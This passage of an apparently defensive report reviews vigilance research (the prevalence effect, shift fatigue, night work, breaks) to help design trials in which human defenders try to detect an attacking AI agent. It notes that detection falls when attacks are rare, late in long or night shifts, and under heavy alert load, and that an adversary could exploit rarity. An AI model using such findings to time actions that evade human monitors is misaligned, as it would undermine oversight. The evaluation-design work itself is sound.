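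Detection did not decline in the group with fast updates and frequent signals. Its signals came about every 19 seconds, which may have kept people engaged or willing to respond, but the result could also be chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how detection changed over time, so the experiment doesn't establish that this group was immune to the decline.

The group whose detection didn't decline also affects the size of the average fall. The 11-point figure weights each group equally. Weighting each signal equally instead gives a smaller fall of 7 points, from 80.6% to 73.6%, because more than half of the signals went to that group. Detection in the other three groups fell by 12.5, 16.7 and 15.6 points. The group with fast updates and rare signals, which most resembles a busy security team, had the lowest detection and the largest fall.

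Because of the three-second limit, a volunteer who noticed a match but pressed the bar after four seconds was scored with both a miss and a false alarm, so someone who only became slower would seem to be detecting less. Late responses can't explain most of the 313 misses, because a false-alarm rate below 1% means there were at most about 100 false alarms. But they could explain some or all of the 25 additional misses in the last period compared with the first.

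The pace of updates affected detection more than time on task did. Over the whole session, people detected 88.8% of signals when updates were slow and 66.5% when they were fast. Even the fast rate was below 24 events a minute, the usual dividing line between slow and fast in vigilance research. Sawyer and colleagues kept it lower because people in a pilot test could not do the task effectively at 24 or more.

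Volunteers also rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 53.6, just above the middle of the scale, although the researchers call it high. It was 47.6 with slow updates and 59.6 with fast ones. These ratings show that a faster display felt harder, but they are weak evidence that the task exhausted anyone.

### When attacks are rare

Rare signals are harder to detect, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect can lower detection from the start of a watch. The two are easy to confuse in a trial where attacks become less frequent over the day.

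In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect with a simulated clerical job handling emails that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate than at the higher rates.

Accuracy followed a roughly logarithmic curve, so cutting the share of attacks by a given factor always lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 20% to 5%, a factor of four, should therefore lower accuracy about as much as going from 5% to 1%, a factor of five. Real intrusions probably make up far less than 1% of alerts, and the curve predicts still worse detection there. But the experiment didn't test such low rates, and a logarithmic curve can't continue indefinitely, since it would eventually predict a detection rate below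 zero. The curve's low end is also the least precisely measured, because each person saw only three attacks at the lowest rate.

The participants were playing office workers who received attacks, not defenders sorting alerts. Sawyer and colleagues' earlier experiment is closer to a defender's job. With fast updates, people detected 77.2% of signals when 20% of updates held one, and 55.7% when only 5% did. With slow updates, they detected 89.1% and 88.5%. The difference in rarity's effect between the two paces fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so this evidence too is suggestive at best. If the pattern is real, rarity does little harm to detection when people have enough time for each judgement.

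Other kinds of work give some support to the general effect. In the laboratory search task in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity–compliant goods* is less clear. Inspectors searched bags of 100 models for marked ones, and the share of marked models had no significant overall effect on whether they found at least one (p = 0.07). The share made no difference when marks were very faint (22% success) or very obvious (98%). With intermediate marks, inspectors succeeded 67% of the time at the lower share and 80% at the higher share. This increase is weak evidence that expectations affect detection, because a bag with more marked models also gives an inspector more chances to find one. But the results do illustrate that rarity has little room to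 change detection when signals are very faint or very obvious.

Sawyer and Hancock call their finding a prevalence paradox. Better filters remove more attacks before a person sees them, so the remaining attacks are rarer and people become worse at catching them. Even so, a better filter can still reduce the number of successful attacks. If it cuts the attacks that reach a defender from 100 to 20, and the defender's detection rate falls from 80% to 60% as a result, the defender misses 8 attacks instead of 20.

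Sawyer and Hancock also raise the possibility that an adversary could deliberately exploit the effect.

Because of this effect, a trial's detection rate depends on how often the agent attacks. Organisers usually want many attack runs, because each one adds data, but defenders who see several intrusions a day will probably catch a larger share than they would in an ordinary month. The trial is then likely to make the agent look easier to catch than it is, even if every run takes place at the same point in a shift.

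### An hour across three screens

Most participants in these experiments did not have to use any knowledge of security. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) tried to make participants use such knowledge with the Western Australian Cyber Defense Task. Their 25 participants came from an Australian research cooperative for cyber security and a pool of trainee network analysts in the state government. The men averaged 6.4 years of work in the field and the women 5.0.

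Each participant monitored three screens at once. The left screen showed 16 icons, each representing a honeyfile, a decoy document that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. An icon stayed green while its file was untouched. If someone had interfered with the file, the icon flickered between red and green, and the participant had to press a pair of keys. The centre screen showed a queue of alerts, which the participant rated by severity using a memorised scale. The right screen showed bar charts of the number of alerts from each IP address, and the bars grew as the participant rated alerts. When a bar crossed a threshold, the participant had to report its address.

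Each participant did two 60-minute versions of the task in random order. In one version, the task became harder in three ways over the hour. The flicker sped up from 20 to 48 times a second, which made it harder to see. The number of flickering icons increased from 8 to 16 a minute, and the number of bars just below their threshold rose from one to four. In the other version, all three stayed at their hardest settings throughout.

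Performance fell over time in the version where difficulty rose and improved in the version where difficulty was constant. Guidetti and colleagues conclude that the task is a valid test of vigilance, because performance declined in one version and responded to the task's demands. But they had also written that improvement over time would count against the task's validity, and performance did improve in the constant-difficulty version, where time was the main thing that changed.

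The fall in detection is confounded with task difficulty. By the end of the hour, there were twice as many icons, and they were flickering at about the fastest rate people can see. Anyone would probably do worse under those conditions, even someone who had just started.

The improvement also doesn't show that experienced analysts are immune to the decrement. Participants watched a demonstration before each session but were still learning an unfamiliar task, and that learning could have hidden a real loss of attention. Randomising the order of the two versions spread the benefit of practice evenly between them but didn't remove the effect of practice within the hour. A cleaner test would be to train participants until their scores stopped improving and then keep the difficulty constant. Another option would be to make the task easier over the hour, so that rising difficulty couldn't explain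 a fall in performance.

### What the score and the slope mean

The score is not a hit rate. For each two-minute interval, Guidetti and colleagues calculated:

score = 100 × hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The study counted a miss only when the participant did something other than the correct action. Doing nothing was a "non-response", which does not appear in the formula. Suppose someone has 16 hits, 2 misses and 2 false alarms in one interval, for a score of 80%. Later the same person stares at the screens for half the interval without responding, and has 8 hits, 1 miss and 1 false alarm. The score is still 80%, although the number of detections has halved. The score does fall when a participant neglects one screen, because continuing to rate alerts while an icon flickers counts as a miss, but it may not fall when the participant stops responding altogether.

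Greater caution can also raise the score even as detection gets worse. If the same person becomes more reluctant to respond and has 15 hits, 3 misses and no false alarms, the score rises to 83%. A rising score in the constant version could therefore partly reflect fewer false alarms.

The paper describes the trends with Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of time points. The slope was −0.948 with rising difficulty and +0.440 with constant difficulty. The paper doesn't state the unit, which could be percentage points per minute or per two-minute interval. If it is per minute, the rates of change are twice as large.

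The paper's slopes are probably per two-minute interval. The standard error of the accompanying trend test is 56.05, which is the value for 30 time points, so the analysis used two-minute intervals. The slope for the centre screen with rising difficulty was also −1.770, which, if it were per minute, would add up to a fall of more than 100 points in an hour, and that is impossible for a percentage. The table converts the slopes to changes over the hour on that assumption.

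| | Rising difficulty | Constant difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All screens together | −27 points | +13 points |
| Left, flickering icons | −21 points | +7 points |
| Centre, rating alerts | −51 points | +15 points |
| Right, bar charts | +8 points | +6 points |

The largest fall was on the centre screen, where the alerts did not become harder to rate. This was probably because the other two screens required more and more attention, although tiredness could have contributed. The estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from about −75 to −18 points. The right screen showed a small improvement as difficulty rose, but its interval includes zero.

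The trend test assumes that each interval is independent of its neighbors, and the combined scores failed the researchers' check of that assumption in both versions. Such a failure tends to make p-values too small, so the direction of change in individual participants is better evidence than the p-values for the group average. However, *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* gives conflicting counts of individual declines. Its text reports that 24 of 25 people declined when difficulty rose, but one of its tables shows 22 declines out of 26 series, the 26th being the group average.

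A mislabelled table row probably explains the difference. The researchers judged each trend both by calculation and by looking at a graph, and the table sorts the series by whether the two methods agreed. One row lists three series as disagreements but is labelled as an improvement by both methods. If the calculation showed a decline in those three, then 25 of the 26 series declined by calculation. Without the group average, that is 24 of 25 people, as in the text. On this reading, 22 people declined according to the graphs and 21 according to both methods. The constant-difficulty results have no such conflict, and 24 of 25 people improved.

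Nearly all participants did worse as the task became harder, and nearly all improved when it didn't, so a few unusual participants are unlikely to have produced either result. This consistency doesn't help separate the effect of time from the effects of difficulty and practice.

### What an evaluator may assume

An evaluator can reasonably expect detection to be about 10 points lower after 40 minutes when people with little or no security experience compare simple items at a fixed pace. In Sawyer and colleagues' experiment, groups of only six people each ranged from no decline to a 17-point fall. Most of the loss came after the first 30 minutes, but wider vigilance research usually finds an early decline, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that detection will hold steady for the first half hour.

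None of these experiments gives a usable estimate of how much detection declines in working defenders. McIntire's study supports a decline, since its participants included defenders and their detection fell. Guidetti's participants also worked in security, but they improved over the hour unless the task became harder. These results suggest that a defender new to a cyber range could get better during the first hour, while one who already knows the tools could get worse.

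For planning, an evaluator could use a range from no change to a fall of 15 points over the first hour. The upper figure extrapolates from the three of Sawyer's groups that declined, which were made up of volunteers tested for 40 minutes, to professionals working for 60. The 27-point fall in Guidetti's experiment would be a poor upper limit because it includes the effect of making the task harder. The range is suitable for checking whether a trial's conclusion would still hold under a plausible decline, but it is too imprecise to correct the result of an individual run.

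Differences in workload could easily affect detection more than time on task does. In Sawyer's experiment, the detection rate was 22 points lower when updates came twice as fast, a difference twice the average fall over the 40 minutes. If defenders have few alerts to check during one attack run and many false alerts during another, the difference in detection may have little to do with how long they have been watching. Organisers therefore need to record how many alerts each defender faced during every run, as well as the time.

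## Decline over whole shifts and consecutive days

The cyber experiments described so far lasted an hour at most, a small part of a defender's shift. Neither they nor the surveys of cyber operators discussed below scored detection by hour of shift or day of exercise. The participants' ratings in *AEGIS* also do not show whether anyone caught fewer attacks on the last day. Organisations that run exercises may hold suitable logs, since alert software can record when someone dismisses an alert, but scoring detection from a log also requires knowing which alerts were real.

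The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of cyber operators' ratings of their own fatigue, and of performance records from other jobs, mostly ones that involve searching images.

### What NSA operators reported

Dykstra and Paul's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* describes studies of three to five weeks each at four sites of the US National Security Agency (NSA). 126 operators completed 361 surveys, answering one part before an operation and the other immediately after it. Operations lasted 5.12 hours on average (standard deviation 2 hours). Operators rated their fatigue on a 20-point scale, from fully alert to too exhausted to function. They also rated their frustration, workload and own performance.

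In *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, a 2018 conference talk, Paul and Dykstra found that operators' average fatigue rose from 6.19 before an operation to 9.47 after it. Frustration rose from 6.57 to 9.02. They describe the rise in fatigue as 16%, which is the 3.28-point increase as a share of the whole scale. The increase is 53% of the starting value. On average, operators started fairly fresh and finished with fatigue a little below the middle of the scale.

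Operations differed a lot in how much they tired people. The test statistic for fatigue (t = −13.92, 359 degrees of freedom) implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 points for the change in fatigue. On a sizeable minority of operations, people probably finished no more tired than they began.

Paul and Dykstra found that fatigue and frustration rose more in longer operations. The larger of the two correlations with length was 0.36, so length accounted for at most 13% of the variation in either increase. The correlation between length and self-rated performance was only 0.03. With about 350 ratings, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.14, so the two were not strongly related.

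C4ISRNET's *How long is too long for a cyber operation* (2018) wrongly reported that performance drops after five hours. Paul and Dykstra's slides show no such drop and state that operators "always pull through with performance". eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations*, which covered the same talk, correctly reported that self-rated performance had no relationship to mental or physical demand.

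Operations longer than five hours produced about 10% more fatigue and frustration than shorter ones. This comparison can't show that anything changes at five hours, because if fatigue rose steadily from the first minute, longer operations would still be more tiring.

The steady performance ratings aren't good evidence that performance held up. Someone who misses a signal usually doesn't know it, so their rating could stay the same while their detection fell. Dykstra and Paul suspect that working where failure was not an option affected these ratings. The abstract of their 2017 paper on this research, *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations*, links the strain of such work to errors and decreased performance. The survey can support the claim about strain, but it didn't count errors.

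The operators' work also differed from monitoring. In a tactical operation, they use cyber capabilities to achieve a specific effect on a network, as penetration testers do, so they were closer to the attacker in a trial than to its defenders. Dykstra and Paul note that defensive work usually lacks the time pressure of these operations. Overall workload was similar, though, averaging 44.6 out of 100 for the NSA operators. An earlier study that Dykstra and Paul cite found 51.9 for defenders sorting possible intrusions and 40.0 for defenders working on escalated incidents. Defenders could therefore plausibly get about as tired in five hours, but the comparison is loose.

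The length of an operation also doesn't isolate the effect of time, because a difficult target can both keep operators working longer and tire them more per hour. Some operators may have spent hours in the office before an operation began, which is why the survey included questions about when they had arrived and when they had last had a day off.

Dykstra and Paul cite a 2013 US Air Force report by W. Chappelle and colleagues that linked shift work, shift changes and hours worked to high stress and burnout among cyber warfare operators. This is a reason to ask defenders about their recent workload before an exercise, but it doesn't indicate how much less they would detect on the fourth day than on the first.

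### Detection over longer sessions in real jobs

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in Medline but found only four earlier studies that had looked for it in real work. Two of those were about radar. A brief wartime report, which didn't state how many people took part, found that operators' detection fell after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. The other study mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data for 16 operators and found no decline.

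The third study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), followed airport X-ray baggage screeners at work for four months. One group screened for the usual 20 minutes at a time, and the other could screen for up to 60 minutes or stop earlier. Screening software inserted images of simulated threats, so the researchers knew the correct answers. The two groups detected similar shares of the threats, according to a summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. An analysis of 22 screeners found a decline over time when the workload was high, but little sign of one at low or medium workloads. In an earlier simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over 60 minutes, whether or not screeners took breaks.

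Research on mammography has much more data and covers longer sessions. A reader examines X-ray images of a woman's breasts and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed images from 1,069,566 women in England, examined by 360 readers. About 1% of the women had a cancer that was detected at screening or within three years. Cancers were therefore about as rare as signals were in the condition of Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment with the fewest signals.

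The researchers followed performance over as many as 200 consecutive cases, with no break of 20 minutes or more. This took most readers over two hours. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly. Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they recalled fewer healthy women. They also got faster, going from about 74 seconds per case to 55.

These results are good evidence against a collapse in detection, but they don't exclude a moderate decline. Each additional five cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by an estimated 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the detection rate, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

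A similar study in Norway did find a loss. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (2021), Backmann, Larsen and colleagues analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. They counted readings as one batch until the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. The table shows their estimates for three positions in a batch, with d' and c calculated from them.

| Position in batch | Cancers detected | False alarms | d' | c |
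|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.81 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Sensitivity (d') hardly changed. Almost all of the loss came from a stricter criterion, as in much of the laboratory work on shorter tasks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose the same explanation for the English readers. If a defender's criterion rose by 0.12, as it did here between the 10th and 150th cases, a hit rate of 80% would fall to 76% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would fall to 0.7%.

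Both studies used routine records, so something other than time might explain the pattern. Norwegian radiologists could change the order of their cases, and co-workers may have pointed out suspicious ones for them to read first, so Backmann and colleagues left out the first three cases in each batch. They also counted only cancers that at least one of two readers had flagged, so the true detection rates were lower. The English data offer a better check because, for part of the sample, two readers worked through the same cases in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the change.

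Mammogram readers' performance is probably close to the best that can be expected of defenders, because readers decide how long to look at each image and when to take a break. An alert also stays on the screen while a defender considers it, but more alerts keep arriving, and an intruder can do more damage the longer the defender takes to decide.

### Change over the working day

The English study also gives some evidence about time on shift. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of their first session after at least eight hours away from reading. When the researchers counted any break of 20 minutes or more as the start of a new session, the starting rate was 4.7%. That average includes the first sessions of the day, so the starting rate after only a short break must have been below 4.7%. A short break therefore seems to reverse some of the caution that builds up during a session,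 with the rest carrying over into the next. Backmann and colleagues cite another study in which breast radiologists' sensitivity fell and their specificity rose over the day, as expected if their criterion was rising.

If defenders behave similarly, they would be more cautious at the start of their third watch of the day than at the start of their first, even though time on task is zero at both points.

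Hospital radiology has records from longer shifts. Researchers compare a doctor's first reading of an image with the final one, and count a disagreement that could affect the patient as a major discrepancy. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 8,062 images read by ten trainees who worked more than ten hours in a row. Major discrepancies occurred in 2% of readings from the final two hours and 1% of earlier ones. If those two hours accounted for a sixth of the images, the 2% would be only about 27 discrepancies, so the doubling is quite uncertain.

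The review also covers a much larger study by Hanna and colleagues, who examined 2,922,377 readings. Longer shifts and heavier workloads were associated with more major discrepancies, and more of the discrepancies occurred later in shifts. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors occur on average about nine hours into a shift and peak between 10 and 12 hours.

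These results are the most direct evidence that long shifts impair performance on tasks like a defender's. But the time of day also changes over a shift, a backlog may build up, and the hardest cases may arrive at particular hours, so fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline.

### Night shifts

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites an analysis of several industries in which the risk of accidents and injuries was 1.3 times as high on night shifts. The risk was 1.81 times as high on hospital night shifts. Risk also increased with the length of the shift.

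The difference in radiology errors is often much smaller. In the same article, the major discrepancy rates for ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans were 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The overnight increase over the daytime rate was one discrepancy per 10,000 readings in the first group and eight per 10,000 in the second. Both increases were statistically significant, but only the second was large relative to the daytime rate.

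Smaller studies conflict. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts (p = 0.57). However, the sample of 1,006 X-rays included only 99 errors (67 missed findings and 32 false ones), so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the three shifts. A published *Correction* adds that trainees made more errors at night.

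A study of 2,947 ankle X-rays, *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, found more discrepancies outside routine hours. The 7.2% increase in major discrepancies after midnight narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers didn't know how long each doctor had been working, so they couldn't separate the effect of fatigue from that of the time of day.

One hospital's emergency department had slightly fewer corrections to radiology reports at night than by day, although the difference wasn't significant. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* offers two possible reasons. Doctors handled about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital limited them to 12 consecutive hours of work, with 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Either the lighter workload or the limits on hours could have offset the effect of working at night. In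 a cyber defense trial that runs around the clock, scripted users who stop work at 18:00 would also leave the night team with fewer false alerts, so similar detection by day and night would not show that the night team was equally alert.

### How sleep pressure and the body clock combine

Sleep researchers often explain night-time sleepiness with the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. The first process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The second is the body clock, which makes people sleepier at some hours than others, regardless of how long they have been awake. Alertness is usually lowest in the early morning.

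A simple version adds the two together:

P = 1 − (1 − P₀) e^(−h/18)

R = 0.2 cos(2π(t − 5)/24)

sleepiness = P + R

P is sleep pressure, h is hours since waking, and P₀ is the pressure left at waking, set here to 0.1 after a full night's sleep. R is the body clock's effect at time t (24-hour clock), which raises sleepiness most at 05:00 and lowers it most at 17:00. The 18-hour constant is close to one that researchers commonly use, but the size and timing of the rhythm are illustrative. The total is useful only for comparing one moment with another and can't be converted into a detection rate.

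Suppose a defender wakes at 08:00 after a full night's sleep, doesn't nap, and works her first night shift from 22:00 to 08:00. Totals in the table come from unrounded values.

| Time of day | Time on shift | Time awake | Sleep pressure | Body clock | Sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 0 h | 14 h | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 00:00 | 2 h | 16 h | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 02:00 | 4 h | 18 h | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
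| 04:00 | 6 h | 20 h | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 06:00 | 8 h | 22 h | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 08:00 | 10 h | 24 h | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The defender starts work already tired, and her body clock adds to the sleepiness that builds with time awake. From 06:00 to 08:00 her sleepiness falls slightly, even though she has been awake for longer, because her body clock has passed its low point. A straight line fitted to sleepiness against time on shift would not show this drop.

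If she works a day shift from 08:00 to 18:00 after waking at 07:00, sleep pressure rises all day, but her body clock offsets most of the increase and her sleepiness stays between about 0.25 and 0.32. The effects of ten hours on shift can vary greatly with the start time, so evidence from day shifts is a poor basis for predicting the last hours of a night shift.

The model describes only sleepiness. It leaves out boredom, workload and the caution that built up in the mammography readers, any of which could lower detection in a well-rested person at noon.

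### Several days in a row

Whether the second night is worse than the first depends largely on how much the defender sleeps in between. In the model, sleep pressure falls quickly during sleep, with a time constant of about four hours. If she sleeps from 09:00 to 14:00, her sleepiness at 06:00 on the second night is 0.88, slightly lower than the 0.93 of the first night, which was hard partly because she had been awake since the previous morning. If she sleeps only until 12:00, it is 0.96. Organisers therefore can't tell whether she is sleepier on the second night without knowing how long she slept.

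The simple model is less useful for a long exercise with short nights. If someone sleeps six hours a night, the equations predict a small increase in sleep pressure at waking that levels off after about two nights. This levelling off follows from how the equations work and isn't evidence that people stop getting worse. The accident figures don't show whether people stop getting worse either, because they combine all night shifts and don't compare the first in a series with the fourth.

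Performance doesn't always decline over long periods of work. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied people paid to do small online image tasks, some for several months. The table shows workers' average accuracy at the start and end of their time on a task, for those who completed it at least 100 times.

| Task | Workers | Median total work | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
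|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 23.2 hours | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 14.6 hours | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 6.0 hours | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Average accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, which is evidence against repetition alone steadily lowering quality over weeks. This provides little evidence about fatigue within a shift, because the researchers tracked each person's whole history with a task, not the hours worked in one sitting. Someone who worked 20 minutes a day for two months would count as a long-term worker.

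The workers could also stop whenever they felt tired or bored, and people who disliked the task or did it badly may have left before reaching 100. Hata and colleagues contrast this with a US Air Force finding that airmen's cognitive performance and physical condition kept deteriorating during long, mandatory shifts. Defenders on an exercise rota are more like the airmen, since they can't log off when they stop concentrating.

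Effort can also decline gradually without reducing accuracy. In the image-description task, the share of distinct two-word phrases in consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4%, so people repeated themselves slightly more. Hata and colleagues regard this as workers settling into a stable strategy, and it did little harm in this task. A defender who settles into a routine might handle familiar alerts faster and just as accurately, but be less likely to investigate an unfamiliar one.

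### Applying these figures to defenders

The radiology results are hard to convert into an expected loss for defenders because the tasks start from such different error rates. For a defender who misses 20% of critical signals early in a shift, the trainees' increase from 1% to 2% could mean a miss rate of 21% if it carries over as one extra error per hundred, 33% if it doubles the odds of an error, or 40% if it doubles the error rate. The radiology data don't show which conversion is right, and a major discrepancy isn't the same as a missed signal.

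For a day shift of up to eight hours with normal sleep, an evaluator could reasonably start by assuming that performance changes little across the shift, beyond the change within each watch. This assumption relies on the body clock and on the moderate changes seen in mammography, and nobody has tested it in defenders. For the final two hours of a shift longer than ten hours, or for work between about 02:00 and 08:00, an evaluator should check whether the trial's conclusion would hold if misses rose from 20% to any value from 21% to 40%. If it would not, the evaluator needs to measure the trial's own defenders at those hours.

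## Setting watch lengths, breaks and rotation

Organisers decide how long each defender watches before a break, and the right schedule depends on what the trial is for.

To compare two agents, organisers should keep defenders equally fresh for every run. Short watches and regular rest make it less likely that one agent looks stealthier only because it attacked later, when defenders were more tired. To estimate how often a particular organisation would catch an agent, organisers should copy that organisation's normal rota, including its long watches, because any decline in the defenders' performance is part of what they are measuring.

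Results from rested and tired teams are not interchangeable. An agent that gets past a rested team would probably get past a tired one too. But if a rested team catches an agent, the organisation's own defenders might still miss it two hours into a watch.

### Rest and changes of task

In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared full rest with several changes of task. Students watched a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. An interruption of 1 minute 46 seconds came after about two minutes in the first experiment and about three and a half in the second. Some students rested while a countdown showed the time left, some did another task, and some carried on with the ovals. Everyone then worked on the ovals.

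The researchers measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′ that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The table shows how sensitivity changed after the interruption, with 95% intervals for A′. The first experiment had 266 students and the second had 521.

| During the interruption | Students (1st, 2nd) | Change in A′, 1st | Change in A′, 2nd | Change in response time, 2nd |
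|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 90, 130 | +0.016 (0.001 to 0.031) | +0.053 (0.034 to 0.072) | −12 ms |
| Matched letters from memory | –, 96 | – | +0.024 (−0.001 to 0.049) | +4 ms |
| Watched for a rare letter | 84, 95 | −0.024 (−0.042 to −0.007) | +0.004 (−0.019 to 0.027) | +25 ms |
| Matched dot positions from memory | –, 91 | – | −0.011 (−0.035 to 0.013) | +18 ms |
| Carried on | 92, 109 | −0.025 (−0.042 to −0.008) | −0.043 (−0.065 to −0.020) | +41 ms |

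Sensitivity clearly improved only after rest. In the second experiment, average A′ fell from 0.900 to 0.865 before the interruption. The students given a rest, which lasted less than two minutes, averaged 0.913 afterward.

The results for watching letters conflict, perhaps because the baselines differed. In the first experiment, the researchers compared performance with the average for the whole period before the interruption. In the second, they used only the later half of that period, when students had already got worse, so the baseline was easier to match.

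Helton and Russell argue that recovery depends on how much the new task overlaps with the old one. They predicted that people would recover most after rest, then after matching letters, then after the other two tasks in either order, and least after carrying on. The results matched this prediction for both sensitivity and response time. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders would have matched, but anyone who expects rest to help would put it first and carrying on last. With those two places fixed, 2 of the 6 possible orders for the other three tasks fit, so chance would produce a match one time in three. The evidence for rest is much stronger than the evidence for any particular change of task.

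The sessions were also very short. The second experiment lasted about seven minutes, and the researchers followed students for less than two minutes after the interruption. The results don't show how long the benefit lasts or how much rest a defender needs after an hour on watch.

Studies of longer and more realistic tasks give less support for breaks. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found that ten-minute breaks during an hour of simulated screening reduced distress but did not affect performance. In a 2019 experiment by A. Chavaillaz and colleagues, novices did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they wanted. No group worked without breaks, so the experiment shows only that the break schedule mattered little.

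Breaks are still worth including in a trial that needs fresh defenders, because they are easy to add and may help. Organisers should tell defenders exactly when each break ends and give them nothing to monitor during it. Helton and Russell suggest that people who don't know when work will resume keep watching for it, so the break becomes more time spent on watch. A defender who has to check a phone for urgent alerts isn't fully resting.

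Rotation between monitoring and investigation is harder to judge. Both tasks involve reading logs and keeping addresses and times in mind, so Helton and Russell's theory would predict less recovery from investigating than from rest. But investigators set their own pace and have a definite question to answer. Rotation can also change what defenders expect. Someone who has just spent half an hour confirming an intrusion may be more ready to report another when they return to the alert queue. A rest between investigating and monitoring would give defenders some recovery, although they would still remember what they found.

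### How long a watch should last

Sawyer and colleagues propose 30-minute shifts for people who monitor networks. They base this on a drop in one ten-minute period among 24 people. Nobody in the experiment stopped at 30 minutes or took a break, so it doesn't show that either would have helped. A shorter watch would also have done little for the group with fast updates and rare signals, because they detected only 60% of signals even in the first ten minutes. A team in that position may do better to add people so that each has fewer events to judge, which the researchers also suggest.

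European airports have a stricter limit. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage, hold baggage or cargo by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten. A February 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449*, did not change these limits.

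The rule applies only when images arrive without interruption, so a similar rule for defenders wouldn't cover someone whose queue is often empty. It also lets screeners spend the ten minutes on another job at the checkpoint, which Helton and Russell's results suggest may be less effective than rest.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger call the 20-minute rule a precaution without a clear empirical basis. In their later field study, Buser and colleagues report, citing an airport security expert, that the figure probably came from general vigilance research rather than studies of X-ray screening. The rule therefore adds little independent support for Sawyer's proposal.

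That field study is a better guide to what happens when people watch for longer. Screeners allowed up to 60 minutes averaged 35 minutes per session, compared with 21 in the control group. They detected 85.5% of simulated threats, and the control group detected 85.7%. The groups had only 22 and 19 people, so the true difference could be about four percentage points either way. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, which would hide some of the decline that a fixed 60-minute watch might cause. Those who answered a survey said screening became difficult after 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 minutes was ideal.

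Workload affects how long screeners can work before detection declines. R. Meuter and P. Lacherez analysed records from another airport in 2016 and found that detection held steady when images came slowly. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Buser and colleagues also found a decline only under high workload, and suggest that airports could allow screening for 30 to 40 minutes at a time if other studies confirm their results.

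Thirty minutes is a reasonable but unproven limit for a watch when defenders face a fast, continuous stream of events. Watches of 40 to 60 minutes are easier to justify when alerts wait in a queue and defenders work through them at their own pace, since Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that such conditions help mammogram readers avoid the usual decline in performance over time.

Letting defenders choose their own breaks suits people who tire at different rates. In a trial, though, defenders would tend to take breaks when they were tired or the queue was quiet, so the timing of breaks would depend on things that also affect detection. A fixed schedule avoids this problem. If organisers allow free breaks, they need to record when each one began and why.

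### Artificial signals

People miss more attacks when attacks are rare, so organisers could add artificial signals that imitate attacks and that defenders should report. Airports do this with threat image projection, the software that supplied the simulated threats in the field study. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes two possible benefits: screeners see threats more often, and they get regular feedback on their performance, which real threats are too rare to provide.

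In the field study, screeners who were allowed longer watches saw an average of 287 artificial threats among 13,073 images, or about one every six or seven minutes. They also learned immediately when an image contained one. Their steady detection may have depended on the frequent threats and immediate feedback, so it is weaker evidence for long watches in a security team that sees no attack for hours.

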